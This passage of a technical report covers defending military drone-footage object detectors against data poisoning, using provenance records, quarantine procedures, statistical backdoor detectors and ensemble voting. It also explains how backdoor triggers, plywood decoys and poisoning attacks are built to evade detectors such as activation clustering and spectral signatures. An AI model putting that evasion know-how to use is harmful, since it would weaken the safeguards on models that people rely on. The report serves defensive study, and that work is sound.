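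The NSA and its partners suggest a consensus rule for web data, such as trusting an image and its caption only if many sites carry them. An attacker would then have to alter all those sites. Agreement among several drones does not give the same protection, because one plywood decoy can fool every daylight camera that passes over it.

The owner can also limit how much any one group contributes. With at most five images per site, the four decoy sites supply 20 images instead of 50, and their share of the launcher class falls from 20% to 9%. The enemy would have to build decoys at ten sites to get all 50 images in. A limit per unit would be less effective against decoys and might exclude more real images, because one unit may film most of the real launchers in a month. But it would restrict how much someone with a unit's stolen credentials could add.

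Suppose a strike team finds splinters of wood at one of the sites in June, suggesting that the target was a decoy. The owner can look up every image from that site, every cropped or mirrored copy and every training set that contains them, then remove the images or relabel them "decoy". Detector versions 9 and 10 were trained on these images, so the owner also needs to recheck the pseudo-labels those versions produced. Removing an image does not change a detector already trained on it, but the record shows which detectors are affected.

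### When the record is missing or wrong

Real records will have gaps, and the owner can handle an image with an incomplete record in three ways. Rejecting the image keeps it out of training. Accepting it with a mark gives it full weight but makes it easy to find and remove later. Down-weighting it multiplies its error in the loss by a number below one. At a weight of 0.2, the 50 disguised launchers labeled "truck" count as ten, and the detector's best estimate of the probability that such an object is a launcher rises from 80% to 200/210, or 95%.

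Down-weighting is a poor defence against backdoors. If no clean image contradicts the trigger, training still pushes the detector toward the behaviour the adversary wants, only more slowly. The owner should therefore down-weight images that may be inaccurate and reject those that someone may have tampered with.

Rejecting all doubtful data is also risky. If footage is rejected when a drone's navigation is jammed, an enemy can use jamming to keep a whole sector out of the next model's training data. The decisions below are judgements for the running example, not rules from published guidance.

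| Problem | Usual decision | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Captured device or stolen key | Reject what arrives after the loss | Accept what headquarters logged before it |
| Clock or position wrong because of jamming | Accept with a mark | Reject if the label depends on the time or place |
| Disconnected unit | Accept with a mark once the signatures pass | Reject if the authority has revoked the certificate |
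| Metadata lost in conversion | Use the signed original instead | Down-weight if nobody can find it; reject in rare classes |
| Record too secret to share | Accept with a mark if its holder will answer questions | Down-weight if the holder will not |
| Old data without records | Accept with a mark | Reject in rare classes if a new inspection leaves doubt |
| Partner data with a hidden history | Down-weight, and limit as one source | Reject in rare classes without corroboration |

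If the enemy captures a drone on 12 March and extracts its signing key, it can forge a clip dated 10 March with a valid signature. To establish which clips predate the capture, headquarters can rely only on its own log of what had arrived by the 12th. The trusted time-stamp in the C2PA standard serves the same purpose, because an outside authority confirms that a file existed at a certain time. Each camera also needs its own key. If all 20 units shared one, a single captured drone would put the whole month's intake in doubt. A chip that never releases the key prevents copying, but the enemy can still use the captured camera to produce signed footage of a plywood decoy.

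During jamming, even a camera that nobody has tampered with will sign false coordinates. Software can catch a jump of 40 km in ten seconds but may miss a slow drift in position. The pictures are still good training material. The owner can treat the whole flight as one group, and the recording numbers preserve the order of the clips even when the clock is wrong.

Units can sign data offline. C2PA lets them add the time-stamp and the certificate's status later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired, so a 30-day certificate would expire before a unit cut off for 40 days could add them. To check signatures, a disconnected network needs the signers' certificates in advance. NSA notes that such networks already routinely load certificates to install software.

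A more ordinary problem is that many programs drop metadata when they convert a video to another format. One of the two ways C2PA offers to find the lost record is a *fingerprint*, a code computed from what the picture shows, so it survives small changes to the file. It can also match near-duplicates, and C2PA recommends that a person review the result. With drone video, it may return a neighbouring frame, which is still enough to identify the clip.

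The alternative is an invisible *watermark*, a faint pattern added to the picture to encode an identifier. It suits news photographs but looks like a bad idea for training data. If each camera adds its own pattern and one camera films most of the launchers, the detector could learn to associate that pattern with launchers. This is an inference from Zeng and colleagues' experiments, in which models readily learned faint patterns.

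NSA also warns that media should not automatically be trusted less because its provenance is missing. This is reasonable for public media, where credentials are optional, but less so for a military force whose cameras all digitally sign their files, because someone there should be able to explain why a record is missing.

Secrecy makes it harder to record where an image came from, because the place and unit may be more sensitive than the image itself. On a shared platform such as Avengers Labs, the ministry could replace each unit's name with a random number and keep the list matching numbers to names private. Developers could then limit each unit's share of the training data without learning who filmed what. A hash of the name would not protect the unit, since anyone could hash all 20 unit names and look for a match.

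The owner can hash and sign the 100,000 old, vetted images now. This makes later changes detectable, but not earlier ones. Staff can't inspect all the images again, but they could probably recheck the 200 launcher images in a day.

Partner data is harder to trace because the owner cannot reconstruct any of its history. NSA and its partner agencies suggest asking suppliers for a formal certificate that their data contain no known compromised material. A supplier that didn't know its images showed plywood decoys could sign this in good faith. Because the owner cannot trace the data within the partner's forces, it should count the partner as one source, however many units the partner has.

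### How well the published guidance fits field sensors

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review the data security sheet, so the sheet is advice, not a binding rule. Its most useful recommendation for a retraining cycle is to give new data and user feedback the same protection as the original training data, which means operators' corrections need signatures too.

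Some of the advice from NSA and its partners fits this setting badly. They write that slow changes more likely indicate drift, and abrupt ones an attack. But an attacker can poison data gradually, and a harmless event such as the first snow of winter can cause an abrupt change. They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, which helps against wrong labels but hardly at all against a backdoor.

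Much of the sheet's detail is about web data. It describes how attackers can edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, too late for anyone to revert the edits, and recommends randomising the snapshots. A force can similarly vary the cut-off date for each month's footage. This would hamper an intruder who needs access at the right moment, but not an enemy who leaves decoys out all month.

AI 100-2, a report by the US standards institute NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. It is meant to provide a common language, which makes it useful for writing contracts and comparing assessments. The NSA sheet is more useful for designing a provenance record.

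NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) describes methods of varying strength for tying metadata to a file, so that the metadata stay attached when data move between allies. A companion standard covers confidentiality labels, which state who may see the data and are unrelated to labels such as "launcher". NATO includes both in the standards for its Federated Mission Networking programme, which connects allied networks. According to Isode (2026), a company that sells software for such labels, the binding standard makes a digital signature optional. A valid signature shows that the label belongs to the data and that nobody has modified the data, and it usually shows who originated them. A force that relies on a partner's data should therefore insist on a signature.

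C2PA's standard is the closest fit for cameras, though the coalition is still developing it. Version 2.3, *Content Credentials* (2026), came out in January and has hashes, offline signing and an edit history that field units can use. It also allows custom entries, which could record the unit and the detector version. If a file format cannot contain the record, the record can go in a separate file, which might suit raw radar recordings. But a force would need its own certificate authority instead of the coalition's public list of trusted signers. It should also block automatic web look-ups of records, because C2PA warns that these can make a viewer's software contact an outside server.

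Many fielded cameras cannot yet sign their footage. The NSA accepts that some organisations will be unable to buy cameras that can, and encourages them to add credentials at a later stage. Headquarters could hash and sign each clip on arrival. This would protect the data from storage through training, the stages where most insiders work, but not on the drone, the radio link or the memory card.

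## Quarantining and vetting new data

Even with a complete record for every image, the owner has to decide which images the next model may learn from. *Quarantine* means holding new data apart from the training set until it passes defined checks. In the running example, the month's 5,000 images go into a separate store that the training software cannot read.

NSA and its partner agencies want owners to verify data before taking it in and to sanitise the training set before every training run, including fine-tuning. For public sources such as Wikipedia, they suggest freezing edits until someone has reviewed them, which is effectively a quarantine. The agencies do not specify the order of the checks or who may override them, so the procedure below for the running example is this report's judgement.

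### The intake procedure

| Step | Exit criterion | Who may override a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the batch | The files match a fixed list of hashes | Nobody |
| 2. Check the records | Signatures are valid and someone has explained any gaps | Data custodian, who marks the image |
| 3. Remove near-duplicates | Each clip supplies one image per object | Data custodian, for rare classes |
| 4. Limit each source | No site or unit exceeds its share of a class | Custodian and an intelligence analyst together |
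| 5. Compare with other evidence | Another sensor or a later report supports each rare object | Custodian and analyst together |
| 6. Re-label a sample blind | At most two of 300 labels are wrong | Nobody; annotators re-label the batch |
| 7. Run statistical detectors | A person has explained every alarm | Custodian and analyst together |
| 8. Accept, hold or reject | Every image has a decision, a reason and a name | Not applicable |

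A batch enters quarantine once headquarters closes it. Anything that arrives later waits for the next batch, because otherwise someone could slip images in after the early checks. Until the batch leaves quarantine, none of its images may enter the training set, the test set or the averages that the checks use for comparison.

Near-duplicate images have to be removed early. The 50 staged images of launchers in the damage estimate came from ten clips, so keeping one image per clip leaves ten. The staged share of the batch hardly changes, because the other clips shrink too. But the 200 vetted images of launchers stay, so the staged share of the launcher class falls from 20% to under 5% (10 of 210). A real launcher filmed once also loses most of its frames, but an annotator can keep a few that show it from clearly different sides.

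If a site or unit exceeds its limit, the software should choose at random which images to keep and put the rest on hold. Keeping the images with the highest confidence scores would favour the current detector's existing tendencies, including its mistakes.

In the blind check, annotators see the picture without the detector's box, the crew's report or the existing label. They can answer "decoy" or "cannot tell". This catches labels that someone copied from the detector without looking at the picture, but it won't catch a decoy that fools the annotators too.

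The owner accepts an image into the training set if it passes every check. The owner puts an image on hold if it triggers an unexplained alarm or shows a rare object that no other evidence supports, and rejects it if there is evidence of tampering or if nobody can establish a usable label. The NSA advises owners not to store suspicious data. But it makes more sense to keep rejected images in a sealed archive, since Liezenga and colleagues point out that such images can show what an opponent is trying to do. The archive also lets the owner correct a wrong rejection.

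The data custodian should not be someone whose performance review depends on releasing the next model on time. A commander who needs the update can ask for an override, but the custodian and the analyst should both sign it, and the images should stay marked so that they are easy to withdraw. Rejections of large amounts of data also need two signatures, so that no single insider can keep a new enemy vehicle out of the training set.

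### How many images people must inspect

The calculations from here on assume that step 3 removed nothing, so the batch still has 5,000 images, 50 of them staged. A random sample of 300 then has about a 95% chance of containing at least one staged image (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Likewise, if 50 labels in the batch are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of including none of them.

Sampling exposes staged images only if reviewers recognise them. If 1% of the images are staged and reviewers recognise one in five of those, each image they open has a 0.2% chance of exposing the staging, and they need to check about 1,500 images for a 95% chance of detecting it (1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰). At two minutes an image, that takes 50 hours, compared with ten if they recognised every staged image. This calculation assumes that recognising one staged image is independent of recognising another. A decoy that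 fools reviewers in one frame may fool them in every frame, in which case a larger sample would not help.

The rate of one in five is invented, but people do miss things that they seldom encounter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, which is the share of staged images in this batch. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices, so experience alone probably won't solve the problem. The targets missed were also ordinary ones, whereas the enemy builds a decoy to pass for the real thing.

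Adding known examples to the queue seems to help people find rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers either mixed in 50 extra displays known to contain a T or ran a short block in which half the displays contained one, with feedback after each display. False alarms stayed rare. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from people expecting more targets and was largely limited to targets resembling the known examples. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

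Seeding the queue with known decoys also lets the owner measure the recognition rate. If reviewers spot ten of 50 known decoys, the best estimate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The sample they need is then somewhere between 900 and 2,700 images. Software has to remove the known decoys, by their hashes, before the batch leaves quarantine, because any it misses would poison the training data.

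An alternative is to have a second reviewer check every image, but Becker and colleagues call the evidence for this inconclusive and warn that it may be prohibitively expensive.

### What statistical detectors assume

Software can search thousands of images for patterns that nobody would notice in a single image. Each detection method is based on an assumption about how poisoned data differs from clean data.

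An *outlier test* turns each image into a list of numbers and flags images that lie far from the rest. It relies on poison being rare and unlike the other data. This can work well. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of a poisoned collection of captioned web images and retrained a model from scratch on the rest. Most of the poisoned images were easy to separate from the clean ones, and losing the data barely affected the model's normal performance, which the researchers take as a sign that web collections contain a lot of junk. Removing the most unusual 10% of a month's combat footage could do more harm, because those images may be the most valuable ones.

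Outlier tests often measure how far an image is from its nearest neighbours. Five frames from one clip are each other's nearest neighbours, so none of them looks unusual. The owner should remove near-duplicates before running such a test.

*Activation clustering*, which dates from 2018, examines how a trained model processes the images of one class. It records each image's activations, which are the outputs of one of the model's inner layers, reduces them to a few numbers and uses these to split the class into two groups. The method treats a group as suspect if it is much smaller than the other. It assumes that poisoned images are a minority of their class and produce different activations from clean images with the same label.

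*Spectral signatures*, from the same year, use the same activations. The method finds the direction in which they vary most within a class and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. Suppose that a share ε of a class is poisoned, and that the poisoned images lie a distance Δ from the clean ones. The average lies between the two groups, so if other variation is small, the scores are roughly:

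clean image: (εΔ)²

poisoned image: ((1 − ε)Δ)²

Poisoned images score 81 times as high as clean ones when 10% of the class is poisoned, but the two scores are equal when half of the class is poisoned.

The results in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, September 2026) fit this well. Tamang tested both methods on chest X-rays and on 50,000 small pictures of everyday objects. Each poisoned image had a small white square as its trigger and a changed label. The table shows the results for the everyday objects, averaged over five training runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

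| Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of the target class | Poisoned images that clustering flagged | AUROC of spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

Both methods failed at 10%, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. To limit false alarms, Tamang had set the clustering to ignore any group larger than 35% of its class, which probably explains why it flagged nothing. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral method failed. Judging by its formula, it may have failed because the clean and poisoned groups lie equally far from the average when half the class is poisoned.

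When the data contained no poison, clustering flagged nothing in three of the five runs, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, so an owner who ran the method once could easily end up investigating an attack that never happened.

The staged images' share of the class also determines whether the owner should run these methods on new launcher images alone or together with vetted ones. Suppose 20 images of real launchers arrive with the 50 staged ones. If the owner analyses only the new batch, the staged images are the majority, so clustering would flag the 20 real launchers as suspicious, and by the formula they would score about six times as high as the decoys. If the owner includes the 200 vetted launcher images, the staged images make up 19% of the class and score 19 times as high as the real ones. Both results assume that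 the model's activations differ between plywood decoys and steel launchers.

The method can also fail when the poisoned share is very small. If the 50 images show disguised launchers labeled "truck" and join 10,000 vetted truck images, they make up about 0.5% of the class and add ε(1 − ε)Δ², or about 0.005Δ², to the spread of the activations. The difference between trucks in snow and trucks in summer could easily add more, and the method would then rank the images by season.

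Clustering and spectral signatures also need a model that has already learned from the suspect images. The owner has to train a copy of the detector inside the quarantine, read its activations and then delete it, which adds an extra training run every month.

### Attacks built to pass

The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) describes work showing that an attacker can bypass most filters of this type by making poisoned images harder to tell from clean ones in the model's internal features. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) designed attacks against four such methods, including the two above. Another survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), points to triggers that differ from one image to the next. These are among the hardest to catch because many detectors rely on the same few triggers being repeated.

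The methods can also fail on other kinds of data, even when the attack isn't designed to evade them. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) tested an attack whose trigger was a noise laid over spoken commands. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time after the data was filtered with either activation clustering or spectral signatures. The researchers suspect that the methods work better against a patch on a picture than against a quiet noise across a whole recording.

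*Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on models that use data from event cameras, which record each change in brightness and its time. The attack was added while an initially clean model was being updated, and it changed only the times in the recordings. With the best trigger for each case, it succeeded every time in five of six combinations of dataset and model. Re-labelling could not expose it because the labels were already correct. Detectors that add up events over time before inspecting them missed it, and those that examine a model's internal features caught it only in some settings. A simple count of events at each time step caught the versions tested. An owner should therefore vet data in the form in which the model receives it. If a model trains on raw thermal recordings, for example, checking compressed previews is not enough.

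Most of these attackers edited files, so requiring valid camera signatures would stop many of them earlier. A photo of a decoy needs no editing, so it could pass that check. Activation clustering may miss it too. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) notes that the method often depends on an explicit trigger to create a distinctive pattern, and a plywood launcher labelled "launcher" has no trigger.

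### Rejecting data that lowers test accuracy

A more direct approach is to train with and without the new data and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues proposed one such method, *Reject on Negative Impact* (RONI), in 2008. It starts with a model trained only on trusted data, adds one new example, retrains, and rejects the example if the model gets noticeably worse. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that anyone with enough trusted data could train on that alone. An owner whose trusted data are going out of date does not have this option.

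Testing 5,000 images one by one would take 5,000 training runs, but grouping them by the 20 units that contributed them reduces this to 21, including one run for comparison. That is feasible for a small detector, and a unit whose labels are badly wrong should stand out.

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which screens out training data that lowers a model's accuracy, probably won't catch a small attack on one class. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found that RONI generally works against attacks that make a model worse overall but misses most targeted poison that has only a small effect on accuracy. A variant that was given the target did better but still missed most of those examples. Even if the model's owner measured accuracy on launchers separately, two more errors in a test of 100 could easily be chance.

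RONI also can't detect harm that the test set doesn't measure. If the test set has no decoys, images that teach the model to report decoys as launchers won't lower the model's score on it.

### AutoDetect

The TNO team that tried to plant a backdoor in a military vehicle detector also built AutoDetect, a tool for finding the tampered images. It uses an *autoencoder*, a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learned from ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs ordinary scenes well and should reconstruct a strange printed patch poorly.

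The tool resizes each image to 320 by 320 pixels and measures the reconstruction error at every pixel. It then averages the error over a square of 25 by 25 pixels, which it moves across the image one pixel at a time. It fits a bell curve to the averages from clean reference images to model the normal range of error. It flags a new image if the image's highest average is above a chosen percentile of that curve. Liezenga and colleagues recommend the 95th percentile or higher.

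A threshold set at the 95th percentile of error for single squares will flag far more than 5% of clean images, because the test uses the largest error among the almost 88,000 overlapping squares in each image. The owner has to measure the false-alarm rate on clean field images before relying on the threshold.

The military test needed only 99 clean images as a reference, few enough for people to check by hand. The autoencoder needed no training on military images, and such training did not improve the results. The team compared AutoDetect with PAD, which locates and removes patches, and PaDiM, which finds defects in manufactured products.

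| Method | AUROC on military vehicles | AUROC on MS COCO, a large civilian set |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.633 |
| PaDiM | 0.538 | 0.637 |

PaDiM performed close to chance on the military images, probably because battlefields vary far more than a production line. PAD did almost as well as AutoDetect on these images and needs no clean reference images, but it is much slower. The team also quotes results on civilian images for the method in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), which inspects images while a finished detector is in use. AutoDetect scored slightly higher, but there are no results for the other method on military images.

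The owner cannot work out from an AUROC alone how many images to expect in the review queue. If the scores of clean and patched images followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.941 would correspond to catching about 82% of patched images while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones.

The test set held every image twice, once clean and once with a patch, so half of it was poisoned. This makes some figures, though not the AUROC, look much better than they would in service. On another civilian dataset, AutoDetect classified 95% of images correctly. If it misclassified 5% of the clean images and 5% of the poisoned ones, 95% of the images it flagged were poisoned. In a batch with 1% poison, the same error rates would mean that 16% of flagged images were poisoned.

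Patch size is a more serious limit. With its standard squares, AutoDetect had an AUROC of 0.503 on civilian images for patches ten pixels wide and 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide. Matching the square to the ten-pixel patch raised the AUROC only to 0.632. Small patches matter because a launcher may be only a few dozen pixels wide in an image, and a marking on its roof would be smaller still.

Liezenga and colleagues inserted all the patches digitally and say it is unclear whether AutoDetect would find real ones attached to vehicles. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of backdoors in object detectors, cites earlier work in which attacks with synthetic triggers carried over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs, and other work that used a basketball as the trigger. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs may easily reconstruct a basketball or a plywood launcher. Liezenga and colleagues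 do not expect AutoDetect to work well against poison without a patch, and they did not test whether removing the flagged images protects a detector.

AutoDetect takes few resources to run, but it checks for only one type of tampering, visible patches of a certain size. A low score gives almost no indication of whether a scene was staged.

### What to do with 540 flagged images

Suppose a hypothetical detector flags 90% of poisoned images and 10% of clean ones. In the month's batch, it would flag 45 of the 50 staged images and 495 of the 4,950 clean ones, so one in twelve of the 540 flagged images would be poisoned.

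This still helps the reviewers a lot. If they recognise one staged image in five, they will find about nine among the 540, compared with one in a random 540.

The number of alarms is much less informative. A batch without poison would produce 500, or 550 if the first snow of the winter raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 11%. The owner would see more alarms in a harmless snowy month than in the poisoned one.

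Discarding all 540 without inspecting them would leave five staged images in the launcher class. Their share of the class would fall from 20% to 2.4% (5 of 205), too little to make the detector miss many launchers. This would be a good choice if poison were the owner's only concern.

### When the unusual image is the new enemy vehicle

The owner is retraining because the enemy has changed something. Suppose the batch also contains 40 images of a new type of launcher, and the poisoning detector flags 36 of them because they look unlike anything in the vetted set. If everything flagged is discarded, the owner will have paid for a month of collection, labelling and training to get a model trained on only four images of the vehicle it most needs to find.

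Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve this, because the new launcher and the staged one are unusual in the same way. The TNO results suggest which vehicles' images might be wrongly flagged. AutoDetect was best at finding a chessboard patch, whose stark contrast the team describes as rare in the real world. Russian trucks painted in zebra stripes have similarly stark contrast. Nobody seems to have run AutoDetect on them, but it could well flag the pictures a force needs to train its model to recognize the painted trucks.

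Vetting can harm rare classes even without new equipment. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes a defence that tracks how the model's error on each image changes during training. The paper warns that this defence may be more likely to mark images from small classes as suspicious, because the model learns them less steadily, and that removing these images can harm those classes disproportionately.

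The owner has three main ways to keep the new launcher without also admitting the plywood.

| Remedy | Cost in the running example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People review every image in a rare class | About 18 hours for 110 launcher images at ten minutes each | Good decoys pass; launchers labelled "truck" are in another class |
| Another sensor or a later report must confirm the object | Flights, sensor time and risk to crews | The object may have gone |
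| The image waits until more evidence arrives | Little labour, but the next model may not know the new launcher | Waiting achieves nothing if nobody looks for evidence |

Human review is the easiest vetting method to organise but the weakest against a competent enemy. It works best if the reviewers include someone who knows the vehicles, since an equipment specialist may notice a mismatch between wheels and chassis that an ordinary annotator would miss.

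Corroboration is much stronger, but the owner has to choose the evidence carefully. A rule that admits a launcher only if a second flight finds it in the same place would tend to admit plywood decoys and reject real mobile launchers, which have usually moved on by then. Thermal or radar recordings from the first flight are better evidence, as are fresh tracks leading away from the site.

Holding images takes little staff time, but in the meantime units in the field have to use a detector that hasn't been trained on the new vehicle. The acceptable delay depends on how fast the force needs to update. Each image on hold should have a named person responsible for it and a date for the next decision. Otherwise it will stay on hold and never be used, even though nobody decided to reject it.

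The sensible compromise is to treat common and rare classes differently. If the detector flags 300 examples of ordinary trucks, the owner can leave them out of this month's set with little loss, because thousands of vetted examples remain. Someone should still check a sample of the flagged examples for disguised launchers and new paint. Software should not reject a launcher, or an object that fits no known class, unless a person approves.

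If the new launcher is already killing people, the custodian and the analyst can admit a few uncorroborated images under an override. Ten such images would make up less than 5% of a launcher class of 210. Even if all ten are decoys, the harm to the class as a whole should be small. Limiting the number of images does little against a backdoor, so the override should not extend to images that someone may have edited.

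## Training, testing and withdrawing a retrained model

Some poison, such as a photograph of a convincing plywood decoy of a launcher, will pass every check. The owner should therefore assume that the next detector's training set contains a few such images, and train and test the detector accordingly.

### Training 20 models and letting them vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a way to limit the effect of poisoned images without finding them. The method splits the training set into parts that do not overlap, trains a separate model on each part, and uses the label that most of the models give. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based on that image alone, so adding a poisoned image does not move other images to different parts. Adding one image therefore changes one model and at most one vote.

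The owner in the running example can split the drone images by source, so that each of 20 models trains on the 100,000 vetted images plus the 250 images from a different drone unit. Levine and Feizi split all the training data, but Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the guarantee still holds if every model also trains on a shared set known to be clean. They work with networks of linked records, but the theorem applies to any kind of data.

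Say 14 models label an object "launcher" and six label it "truck". The number of corrupted sources that this result can withstand is:

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes for the winning label and the runner-up. The brackets mean rounding down. The value of t is 1 if the owner's rule for ties favours the runner-up and 0 if it favours the winner. The winner of a 14 to 6 vote stays the same if three sources are corrupted, because three changed votes leave 11 to 9. A fourth changed vote makes it 10 to 10, and "launcher" then wins only if the owner decided beforehand that ties count as launchers.

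A corrupted source can change only one vote, whether it poisoned five of its images or all 250, and the owner doesn't need to know which sources are corrupted. Poisoning may account for up to three of the 14 votes for "launcher", but without it the vote would still have been at least 11 to 9. The same count applies to an object that carries a trigger. The answer may still be wrong, since all 20 models may mistake a good plywood decoy for a launcher.

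A busy team could easily break the conditions of the proof. Training has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi fix the order of the images and the random seed. The labels for different sources also have to be independent. If detector version 9 labels the images from all 20 units, one fault in it can affect all 20 models. The guarantee also fails if the owner later moves the month's images into the vetted set, because every model then learns from them. Using unit 14's images to train only model 14 for a year avoids this. Each model would end up with 3,000 field images, and a unit that poisoned its data slowly all year would still control only one vote.

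### When several units film the same decoy

A stolen account affects one source, but a plywood launcher can affect more than one, because several drone units may fly past it. Gosch and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the number of poisoned objects by the number of models each can affect. The result of the vote doesn't change as long as the product is at most r. The table shows how many staged sites each of three votes can withstand if ties go to the runner-up.

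| Units that film each site | 14 to 6 | 17 to 3 | 20 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The 50 staged images in the damage estimate came from four sites. If three different units filmed each site, the images could enter the training data of 12 of the 20 models, and even a unanimous vote would not guarantee that the images had left the result unchanged.

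The owner can group units by the sector they fly in, so that everything filmed in one sector goes to one model. The owner has to draw the sectors before the data arrive, because the proof holds only if no image affects where another goes. With eight sectors there are only eight votes, and a unanimous result withstands three corrupted sectors instead of nine corrupted units. Grouping by sector is probably still the better choice against decoys. Poison in the shared vetted set defeats either arrangement, which is a good reason to recheck the 200 old launcher images first.

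The training data can also be split by time. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) gives guarantees for models trained on data from different periods, provided that the attack began recently enough or lasted only a short time. This would suit an owner worried about an account being hijacked for a few weeks, but it offers little protection against an enemy who leaves decoys out all year.

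### The cost in accuracy and computing

Models trained on less data make more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured the accuracy of the vote without poisoning, and how many training images could be added or removed with the guarantee still covering half of the test images.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy | Images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
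| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| 50,000 everyday objects | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 everyday objects | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

More models did not always give more protection. In a test with 250 models that classified images of everyday objects, each model had only about 200 training images and was right 35% of the time, so the votes were too scattered to guarantee much protection. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also finds that a few robust models can give stronger guarantees than many weak ones, although its method covers only attacks that change labels.

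Levine and Feizi assumed that an attacker could change labels but not pictures, so every model could learn from all the pictures. On the everyday objects, 1,000 models reached 89% accuracy and withstood 392 changed labels. The assumption fits a dishonest annotator, but not an enemy who uses plywood to change what the pictures show.

The running example avoids most of the accuracy loss on known vehicles because all 20 models have the full vetted set. However, the majority vote that protects the detector from plywood decoys also keeps it from learning about new equipment. If four units film a new type of launcher, only four models learn it, and the other 16 outvote them. At least 11 units would have to film the launcher before the vote could change. Once another sensor or a wreck has confirmed the new launcher, the owner can add its images to the vetted set so that all 20 models learn from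 them.

Training also takes longer. Training 20 models on 100,250 images each requires processing about two million images per pass, 19 times as many as training one model on 105,000. The owner can save time by training one model on the vetted images, making 20 copies, and briefly training each copy on a different source's images mixed with some vetted ones.

The drone's computer may be the tighter limit. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training 16 narrow models on separate parts of a set of 1.28 million pictures took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. But the 16 models took about eight times as long to classify the test pictures, and accuracy fell from 52.5% to 18.3% on this hard task with 1,000 classes.

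Wang and Feizi also tested the vote with more poisoned images than its guarantee covers, which is at most eight with 16 models. They put a black square on random training images and changed the labels. With 32 such images, the backdoor worked 70% of the time against a single model and 23% against the vote. With 64, the rates were 85% and 57%, and with 384 the vote made almost no difference (98% and 97%). They explain that a model needs a certain number of poisoned images to learn a trigger, and splitting 32 among 16 models gives each only about two. The protection disappears when there are enough poisoned images for every model to learn the trigger.

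The owner in the running example may find it most practical to release one detector and run the 20 models at headquarters. The guarantee does not cover the released detector, but the votes are still useful. The 20 models share over 99% of their training images and should nearly always agree. If they split 14 to 6 on a vehicle, this month's footage probably affected the answer, and the owner knows which units' images to check first.

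### Testing the model before release

The trusted test set has to reflect current battlefield conditions without including unvetted footage. Staff can film captured vehicles, their own trucks painted like the enemy's, and mock launchers they built from plywood, in different weather and from the heights at which the drones fly.

The test set needs enough images of each class in each condition to give a reliable score. A detector that finds all 30 launchers in the snow images may still miss almost one in ten in service, because a detector with a 10% miss rate would find all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The owner should report "30 of 30" instead of "100%".

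To see what the month's data changed, the owner trains two models with the same settings and random seed, one with the new batch and one without, and tests both on the same images. Say the model without the batch finds 90 of 100 launchers and the model with it finds 81. That gap could easily be chance if the models were tested on different images, but with the same images the owner can count the launchers that only one model finds. If the model with the batch misses ten that the other finds, and finds one that the other misses, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided in that direction only 0.6% of the time (12/2048). The owner should then repeat the comparison with several seeds.

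Reviewers using this method look at the individual changes instead of just rejecting data that lower the score. They can also run both models on the month's unlabelled footage and inspect the frames on which the models disagree. If the model trained with the new batch stops reporting launchers wherever there is no bright tarpaulin, someone may notice the pattern long before it affects a test score.

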